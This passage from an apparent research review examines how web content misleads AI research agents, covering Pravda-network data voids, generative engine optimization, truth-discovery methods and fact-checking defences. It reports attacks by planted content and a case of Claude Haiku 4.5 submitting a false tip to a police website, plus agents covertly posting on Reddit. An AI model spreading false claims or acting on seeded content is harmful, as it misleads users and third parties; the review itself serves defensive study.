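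The evidence for data voids is good, but it does not rule out manipulation. The researchers reasoned that a successful campaign would lead chatbots to cite Pravda on many kinds of question, not just obscure ones. However, a publisher that floods the web should also have most success where few others have written anything, so citations mainly on obscure questions would fit either explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that somebody can create a data void artificially. An article in Lawfare likewise treats both accidental exposure and deliberate seeding as real problems.

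Later studies mostly examined other outlets or broader groups of sites:

| Study | Questions | Systems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories | 10 chatbots | 33% repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts, mostly about obscure Pravda claims | 4 chatbots | 5% supported false claims |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from another Russian outlet, r-FBI | 5 models | About 1 in 6 supported or amplified them |
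| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |

The Demos figures come from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which also reports that 52% of the 3,000 answers directly rebutted the claims. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the two models each gave 128 answers on contested subjects. The rates of 70% and 71% are strong evidence that data voids still mislead newer models. But GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones, so its percentages can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's.

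Other studies counted citations rather than false claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of chatbot answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026) shows that chatbots were still citing such sources in September 2026.

None of these studies estimates how often ordinary users receive such answers. If one question in 1,000 concerned a subject like GDI's, a 70% rate would affect only 0.07% of all answers. But an agent investigating an obscure story about the war in Ukraine would still face a rate close to 70%, so the low average would understate the risk to its user.

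Blocking the Pravda sites would help with search, but an agent could still read their claims on other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia pages and X's Community Notes cited the network as a source.

### What is known about training data

Pages may also influence a chatbot's answers through its training data, but the evidence for this is much thinner than for search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, compared with 37 articles a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly snapshot of roughly two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They could matter more for a narrow subject that the rest of the archive barely covers.

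DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from these pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1, finished training before the network published most of them. The same model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian influence site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model won't necessarily reproduce a site's text just because the site is in the archive. Pravda's documented presence in the archive has grown, but its effect on later models is still a prediction.

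Developers can remove such pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from its training data. This protects the model's own knowledge but not an agent that uses the model to search the live web.

Some propaganda sites contain direct evidence of machine authorship. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined a different network of 84 sites and found fragments of language model prompts in articles on 50 of them. One leaked instruction was "Talk About Putin Positively". Text like this gives an agent much better grounds for discounting a page than a detector's flag does, because it reveals the publisher's aim as well as the use of a model.

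### Pages made to sell products

Commercial publishers have a simpler motive, since a recommendation can bring in customers. Liu's team found 13 providers of generative engine optimization, most of which offered to monitor AI answers and to write or rewrite content. Entry prices among the English-language providers ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. The prices and client numbers these services advertise don't show that their methods work.

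Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and found that the industry's claims went beyond the evidence. Marketers often promise visibility gains of "up to 40%", a figure from an experiment in which researchers rewrote one of five pages they gave to GPT-3.5. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Because the researchers supplied the page, the experiment did not test whether a search engine would find it.

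Rewriting a page can make it harder to find. In a later test that included retrieval from 171,003 documents, rewriting the main text reduced citations in final answers by about 6%. In another benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject produced a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same technique.

Martinez concludes that no reviewed study up to July 2026 had shown a stable, lasting effect on whether different services find a page. Field tests by Liu's team provide some of the missing evidence, but only over a few weeks and mainly for subjects with little other coverage. Agents may still encounter such pages despite the weak evidence, because companies will keep publishing them as long as they believe it works.

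Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) describes what may be an extreme case. Trellner asked two Perplexity models for the best products in 380 software categories and collected 7,534 citations. Three sites that together had 215,128 generated "best software" pages received 181 of the citations (2.4%), across 41 categories. Two of the sites call their homepages a "Facts & Grounding Page", where "grounding" is the industry's term for giving a model retrieved text to answer from.

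The three sites appear to have one owner, because they share a registrar, name servers and a page template. Two of them listed the same top three products for "project estimation software". An agent that counted the sites as independent sources would make the same mistake as one that counted the five chatbot-written dehumidifier lists as independent.

Trellner's report needs confirmation, because nobody appears to have repeated its measurements and shared infrastructure does not prove common ownership. The report also emphasises that 59.8% of citations went to sites outside the 100,000 most popular, but an unpopular site can be a good source. The doctor's page of patient notes, for example, would probably fall outside that list.

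Google (2024) introduced a policy against this kind of flooding, which it calls "scaled content abuse". The policy covers large numbers of unoriginal pages that do little for users and exist mainly to manipulate rankings. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. In May 2026, Google reworded its spam policies to also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. According to PPC Land, the change clarified existing rules and added no new ones.

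Google's policy is only useful if the company can find violations, and motive is hard to establish from a page. *Google ai search spam policy*, an apparent repost on thevergetoday.pages.dev of a story from The Verge, describes how a BBC journalist got Google's AI results to name him the "best hot dog eating tech journalist". That incident and Liu's field tests both predate the change in May, so neither shows how well Google now enforces its rules. Trellner tested Perplexity, which Google's policies do not cover.

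### False material that nobody planned

An agent can also send false information to a real website without being told to deceive anyone. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal work. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

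A police tip form is not a public page, so another agent would not have found the tip through search. If Claude had posted the same claim on a public forum, a search service could have indexed it, and an agent reading it would have seen an ordinary post with no sign of a campaign. This risk is plausible, but the police case does not document it. Zhang's team cites anecdotal reports of agents covertly posting on Reddit and editing Wikipedia, but these do not show how often such posts mislead other agents.

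Experiments can also leave false pages online. Liu's team deleted the posts it controlled but could only ask for the removal of the 13 it had bought. An agent that later finds one of those 13 will read about an invented medical-imaging technique, with no notice that the page was part of a study.

### Platforms where agents post for one another

Agents write most of what other agents read on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) studies political propaganda there, using 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments by 93,713 agents. The data cover 4,662 communities and go up to March 5, 2026.

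These records show agents responding to each other at a large scale, but a reply does not prove that a post influenced the agent. The agent may reply because its owner told it to join discussions, or it may repeat a view that its model would have produced anyway. To show influence, researchers would have to compare what an agent writes or does after reading a post with what the same agent writes or does without reading it.

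Agreement between agents on such a platform is also weak evidence that they are right. With the error correlation of 0.6 used earlier, 100 accounts that run on a handful of models would count as fewer than two independent sources.

Claims from agent-only platforms could spread into ordinary research reports, but only if a search service indexes the posts and an agent treats them as evidence. Liu's tests show that services readily cite material from open platforms, but people chose the subjects, edited the articles and decided where to publish them. It is not yet known whether agents' own conversations have the same effect.

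## Methods for rating sources and corroborating claims

Websites contradicted and copied one another long before chatbots, and database researchers developed methods for deciding which ones to believe. These methods judge a site by the facts it states, so they treat human and machine authors alike. Most of them fail, however, when many pages repeat the same mistake. An agent can also look for refutations, research the publisher, or trace a claim back to whoever made it first. All of these methods depend on the agent reading its sources correctly, and current agents often misread them.

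### Estimating truth and reliability together

Truth discovery methods jointly estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable. The estimates depend on each other because a source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is more likely to be true if reliable sources make it.

Yin, Han and Yu (2008), in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*, introduced a well-known method called TruthFinder. One of their examples is a book, *Rapid Contextual Design*, for which some online shops list one author and others list three. TruthFinder gives every site the same trust at first, then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

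1. It calculates its confidence in each claim from the trust of the sites that make it, minus the support for conflicting claims. A site with trust $t$ contributes $-\ln(1-t)$.
2. It resets each site's trust to the average confidence of that site's claims.

Suppose four sites make three claims about a dehumidifier. Two magazines report that it removes 20 litres a day and has a 5-litre tank. The manufacturer's page gives 25 litres a day and the same tank. A product list repeats the 25 litres and doesn't mention the tank. In a simplified version of the method, where conflicting claims count fully against each other, the confidence in a claim with support $\sigma$ and a rival with support $\sigma'$ is $1/(1+e^{-(\sigma-\sigma')})$:

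| Round | 20 litres | 25 litres | 5-litre tank | Trust in each magazine | Trust in manufacturer | Trust in product list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 98% | 83% | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | 99% | 94% | 55% | 12% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% | 99.8% | 99% | 50% | 1% |

A simple vote on the output would be a tie. The claim about the tank breaks the tie because nobody disputes it, so the magazines and the manufacturer gain trust from it, while the list does not. In the second round, the magazines' shared figure has slightly more support, and each later round increases the difference.

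The final 99% is far too confident. The list lost only because it made a single claim, and no new evidence arrived between the first round and the fourth. Such accidents matter less when there are thousands of claims. The full version of TruthFinder also damps its scores, partly because some sites will have copied others.

Researchers cannot easily tell which truth-discovery method works best, because they usually know the right answer for only a small share of the claims. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) examined twelve methods, including majority voting, and found that having so few known answers biases the comparison.

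### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Damping every score equally penalises independent sites along with copiers. A 2009 method by Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava instead estimates which sites depend on each other. It relies on the fact that independent sites will often agree on the truth if they are careful, but will rarely make the same mistake.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, restate the model behind it. A source gives the true value with probability $A$, and gives each of $n$ possible false values with probability $(1-A)/n$. Two independent sources that are equally accurate then share a true value with probability $A^2$ and a false one with probability $(1-A)^2/n$. If the second source copies each value with probability $c$, and otherwise works independently, these probabilities become

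$$cA+(1-c)A^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad c(1-A)+(1-c)\frac{(1-A)^2}{n}$$

With $A=0.8$, $n=10$ and $c=0.8$, each fact that two pages both state changes the odds of copying as follows:

| The two pages give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
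| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as much evidence of copying as about 20 shared correct claims. Two pages about the same dehumidifier may both give the correct voltage because each took it from the label, but if they give the same wrong tank size, one probably got it from the other, or both got it from a third page.

The ratio of 40 depends on all false values being equally likely. A common misconception is much more likely than other mistakes, so two sites could make it independently. Dong's team describes a variant that learns from the data how common each value is.

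Chatbots also make some mistakes far more often than others, so two site owners who ask the same model about the tank may publish the same wrong figure without seeing each other's pages. The test would report this as copying, which is unfair to the second owner but harmless for the agent, because the two pages still aren't independent evidence.

### Scoring a site by its facts

Knowledge-Based Trust, which Dong's team developed at Google, rates a site by the share of its facts that are probably correct. Programs extract facts from each page as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The system gives each source a starting accuracy, often 0.8, estimates the true values, then re-estimates the accuracies in a loop much like TruthFinder's.

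The main addition is a way to avoid blaming a site for the extraction programs' errors, which earlier work had found to be far more common than errors on the pages. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as the USA, two give it as Kenya and two don't mention it. Five programs read the eight pages and return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Half of the "Kenya" readings come from the two least reliable programs. Because the system estimates the reliability of the programs as well as the pages, it can discount those readings as probable extraction errors.

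The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages on 5.6 million sites. They checked 100 sites that had scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. An agent could use such a score to find accurate sites that few other sites link to, possibly including the doctor's page of patient notes.

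However, about 74% of addresses yielded fewer than five facts, which is too few for a score. The system can pool pages from one site, which helps with a magazine but makes less sense for a forum with thousands of authors. The most common score was about 0.8, the same as the default starting value, so some of those scores may reflect a lack of evidence.

Easy facts can also inflate a score. In the check of 100 high-scoring sites, 12 had too few non-trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, could score well by stating that each film is in Hindi. The method also can't directly rate a claim like "this is the best dehumidifier", because no reference source lists a correct value for it.

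### How agreeing pages defeat these methods

Dong's team left copying between sites as an unsolved problem at web scale, and it is a serious problem for a loop that treats agreement as evidence. If the five chatbot-written lists join the earlier table and all claim 25 litres a day, seven sites support 25 litres and two support 20. At a starting trust of 90%, each site multiplies the odds of the figure it supports by ten, so after one round the odds are 100,000 to 1 in favour of 25 litres. Trust in each magazine falls to about 50%. The five lists therefore determine which figure the loop accepts for this machine, and also reduce the magazines' influence on the next one.

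Rating the lists lower doesn't solve this. In Dong's model, a source with accuracy $A$ multiplies the odds of its value against any one rival value by $nA/(1-A)$, where $n$ is the number of possible false values. With ten possible false values, two magazines that are right 90% of the time contribute a factor of $90^2=8{,}100$. Five lists that are right only 60% of the time contribute $15^5$, or about 760,000. The agent would favour the magazines' value only if it rated the lists below about 38% or recognised that they were copies. If it counted the five lists as 1.1 effective sources, the figure calculated earlier for five answers from one model, they would contribute a factor of only about 20, far below the magazines' 8,100.

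The test for shared mistakes compares values instead of sentences, so paraphrasing does not directly weaken it. A filter that looks for repeated phrases will miss a reworded copy, but the copy will still contain the wrong tank size. The agent has to recognise that "25 litres" and "6.6 gallons" are the same claim, which a language model can usually do.

The agent does need to know which values are wrong to use this test, though, and a flood of pages repeating them can hide that. Suppose two lists share 12 figures, three of them false. If the agent knows which three, the likelihood ratio for copying is $1.2^9\times40^3$, or roughly 330,000. If the flood leads the agent to take all 12 for true, the ratio is only $1.2^{12}$, or about 9.

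An agent can escape this circle by starting from facts it has good reason to believe, such as a magazine's measurements or the label on the machine. Dong's team tested a version of this by setting the starting accuracies from Freebase, a database of facts, instead of using one default for all. The system's score for ranking true claims above false ones rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied more than half of the labels used to score the test, which may have inflated the gain.

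Comparing every pair of pages is more practical for an agent than for a search engine. A set of 119 million pages contains about seven quadrillion pairs, but the 25 pages behind one report form only 300. However, pages on one question may share only a few checkable figures, and a publisher who varies the false figures from page to page will leave few shared mistakes. Those pages would contradict one another, which is also a warning sign.

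### Reliability scores in retrieval-augmented generation

A system that answers from retrieved pages can use reliability scores at two points. It can rank reliable sites higher before the model reads anything, or it can pass the scores to the model along with the text. Ranking saves reading time, but it can remove a correct page without anyone noticing. Passing on the scores keeps every page available, but it depends on the model using the scores sensibly.

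Either approach needs a rule for sites with no record. If a new site starts at 0.8, it multiplies the odds by 40 in the example above, while a site with a long record at 0.7 multiplies them by 23, so a publisher with a mediocre record would gain by moving to a new address. A factor close to 1 is a safer default for an unknown site, though it disadvantages honest newcomers, as does giving no credit to a new signed identity.

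The agent can't build a record for a site in the middle of a search, so somebody has to check facts in advance. They also have to repeat the checks to keep the scores up to date as sites change hands or start publishing machine-written text. For unfamiliar sites, the agent can instead research the publisher when the question comes up.

Schlichtkrull reviews several methods for judging retrieved text. Some methods use a small model to rate the retrieved documents, or discard a document when the main model is confident it is false. Others are trained to rate a source's bias and accuracy from its writing, but style is a poor guide now that models can imitate trustworthy writing. Schlichtkrull's earlier system runs a second search for evidence about the source and gives the results to the model.

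Another system in the review guarantees that if an attacker controls some but not all of the retrieved passages, the information in the others still reaches the answer. The model may nevertheless favor the attacker's claims, and the guarantee offers little protection if all the passages came from one false source.

### Fact-checking as a defence

Schlichtkrull argues in *Attacks by Content* that agents should defend themselves with automated fact-checking, an existing field that tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers. The proposal has five steps:

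1. Choose which claims to check, because checking is expensive and some claims are harmless or almost certainly true.
2. Search for outside evidence for or against each chosen claim.
3. Investigate the source, including who runs it and what they gain.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a defined response when the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Tell the user what the agent decided and why.

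The second step can start with a database of published fact-checks. Researchers usually treat using fact-checks in tests as cheating, because none exist when a claim first appears. Agents can use them, and since misleading claims often come back, the database may already cover the claim.

To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4, covering charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a model had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. Some versions added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The averages here cover all 19 models:

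| What the model received | Average of 19 models | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | 88% | 62% | 90% | 98% |
| Document and refutation | 39% | 15% | 45% | 77% |
| Document and source warning | 15% | 2% | 25% | 38% |
| All three | 5% | 0% | 7% | 32% |

Each percentage is the share of misleading documents that the model passed on, so lower is better. The source warning helped more than the refutation with every model. This may be because a refutation leaves the model with two conflicting statements to weigh, while a warning gives it a reason to reject everything in the document.

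These results measure how well models use good checks, but not how well they find them, because Schlichtkrull supplied every refutation and warning. He notes that the best fact-checking systems judge only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. As a rough illustration, if an agent found the refutation 62% of the time and otherwise behaved as if it had only the document, it would pass on about 58% of the misleading documents instead of 39%.

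Every document in the test was misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Models do sometimes reject true information: in experiments by Chen's team, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed a real program. A test that also attached warnings to accurate documents would show whether the models were weighing the evidence or just following the warning.

Without help, models relayed 99.5% of the fake charity appeals. Appeals often follow a disaster, when users want to give quickly and nobody has yet written about a new charity. Checking an appeal against other pages works badly then, so an agent would do better to suggest an established charity.

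### Looking up what others know about a source

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it and its publisher, as professional fact-checkers do. It is close to Schlichtkrull's third step. A shared test at the 2025 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, measured how well AI systems read laterally. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke's *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* describes the test, which used 30 news articles from 28 outlets.

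Three assessors researched each article, sometimes for several hours. They then agreed on a list of questions a reader should ask about it, with short answers and a weight for each question. The sample list in their instructions is for an opinion piece arguing that the media had wrongly blamed climate change for Canadian wildfires. One question is who the author is, and the answer includes long-standing financial ties to oil companies. Another is whether Canadian wildfires have declined since 1980, as the article claimed, and the answer is that there were fewer fires but they burned a larger area.

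Systems had two tasks. In the first, they proposed ten questions about each article. Perplexity's research agent, which the organisers had given the same instructions as the assessors, did best, covering 35% of the assessors' weighted list of questions. ChatGPT's agent covered 23%. In the second, systems wrote a background report of up to 250 words, and the best one scored 0.23 out of 1.

The reports were rarely wrong. The best one scored only 0.013 for contradicting the assessors' answers, and most others scored similarly. Their main fault was leaving out information the assessors considered important. A score of 1 was unrealistic because a 250-word report can't include every answer, and the systems had to cite a fixed collection of older web pages while the assessors used the live web.

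Zhang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, concludes from this and an earlier round that deciding what to ask is now harder for systems than finding documents. Systems can usually retrieve an answer to a useful question, but models' questions are less varied than experts' and overlap little with them. The assessors' list is only one standard, so a system may lose points for good questions the assessors did not think of.

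One team used trust scores for whole domains when writing its reports, and scored 0.078. This is weak evidence against trust scores, because the team also differed from the leaders in its model and search method, and the results don't include the same system without trust scores.

An agent should write its questions about a source into its plan instead of expecting them to come up. For the dehumidifier lists, it could ask who owns the site, how the site earns money, and whether anyone there has handled the machines.

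### Whether citations support the claims

Corroboration fails if the agent believes that a page supports a claim when it doesn't. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 14 models that wrote cited reports on 130 research questions. A program matched each sentence to its citations and opened the links. A language model then judged whether each source was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

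For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of sources were relevant, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations supported the claims they were cited for. A user who only checks that a few links work and look relevant will therefore miss most of the unsupported claims.

If 77% of citations support their claims and errors are independent, a claim's two citations will both support it only 59% of the time. For a model with a 48% support rate, such as GPT-5.4, this falls to 23%. An agent that counts its own citations as confirmations will be overconfident even when the cited pages are independent.

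More searching made this worse. The researchers limited two models to different numbers of tool calls and measured the share of citations that supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages as the pages accumulate. Some of the drop may come from how they match sentences to citations. They apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that writes longer passages after more searching would fail more often even if it read the pages equally well.

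*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public AI search and research services with 303 questions. In GPT-5's research mode, 79% of citations were accurate, and the listed sources failed to support 12.5% of relevant statements. The corresponding figures for Perplexity's research mode were 58% and 97.5%. GPT-5's ordinary search mode had a citation accuracy of 31%, the lowest in the group of research agents it was compared with.

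The most extreme of these numbers deserve some caution. The judging model's decisions correlated with people's at only 0.62 on a sample of 100. About 15% of the web addresses could not be read, so a statement supported only by a paywalled page would have looked unsupported.

*DeepTRACE* also measures how many of the listed sources an answer needs to cover all its supported statements. Gemini's research agent listed 33 sources on average, of which about a third were needed. This metric is good for detecting padding but poor for assessing corroboration. If two magazines separately measured 20 litres, it would count one of them as unnecessary, although a careful agent should look for that second measurement.

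*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where mistakes arise in three open-source research systems. Each system passes information from searcher agents to researcher agents to an orchestrator that assembles the report. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled outputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and the researcher that wrote notes from several sources made them in 71%.

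Some of these errors were missing or incomplete citations for claims that the sources did support. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, meaning sentences that the agent's inputs did not support at all. In the system that ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations.

Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised the share of fully supported claims from 64.5% to about 70%, with no clear loss in report quality. The standard errors were about four percentage points, so the size of this gain is uncertain. One change gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The snippets also raised the share of citations that were relevant and supportive from 88% to 94%. A builder can apply the same idea by having the agent extract the exact sentence that supports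 a claim, one page at a time, and keep it until the report is finished.

### Tracing a claim or counting pages

Counting the pages that agree takes little work, because the agent has usually retrieved them already. Tracing a claim to its first source takes more, because the agent has to open links and search for distinctive figures, and sometimes it has to give up at a page that cites nothing.

For the dehumidifier, tracing claims to their source is worth the extra work. Machine-written lists share so many errors that reading ten more would barely help. If the agent instead uses those ten page reads for tracing and finds one magazine's measurements, it gains an independent source and can stop counting the blogs that copied the magazine as separate support.

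Tracing a claim to its source can also resolve a contradiction. An agent might trace the 25-litre figure to the manufacturer's specification sheet, which gives the output at 30°C and 80% humidity, while the magazines measured 20 litres in a cooler room. Both figures would then be right, but only the magazines' would apply to a damp basement. Counting the lists that repeat "25 litres" would not reveal this, because they left out the conditions.

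The first source can still be wrong or have an interest in the answer, so finding it does not confirm the claim. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor record, for each source, whether it has a tie to the subject, whether the answer adopts its claim, whether the tie matters for that claim, and whether the answer discloses the tie. If any of the four is unknown, the result is "unresolved" rather than "independent". The researchers have tested only that their software follows these rules on artificial records, so nobody yet knows how accurately a model could fill in the records from real pages.

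An agent that reads 25 pages for a report could trace three claims through four pages each, which would increase its reading by about half. Tracing every sentence this way would take too much reading, but it is reasonable for the few claims that decide the answer, such as the output figure behind a recommendation. The agent can rely on a single page for minor details, such as the colour of a product's casing.

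Counting is the better method when no single first source exists. If the question is whether a dehumidifier starts to rattle after two years, each owner who kept one that long has separate evidence, and thirty complaints are stronger evidence than one. The agent should count owners with their own experience and leave out articles that summarise the same forum thread.
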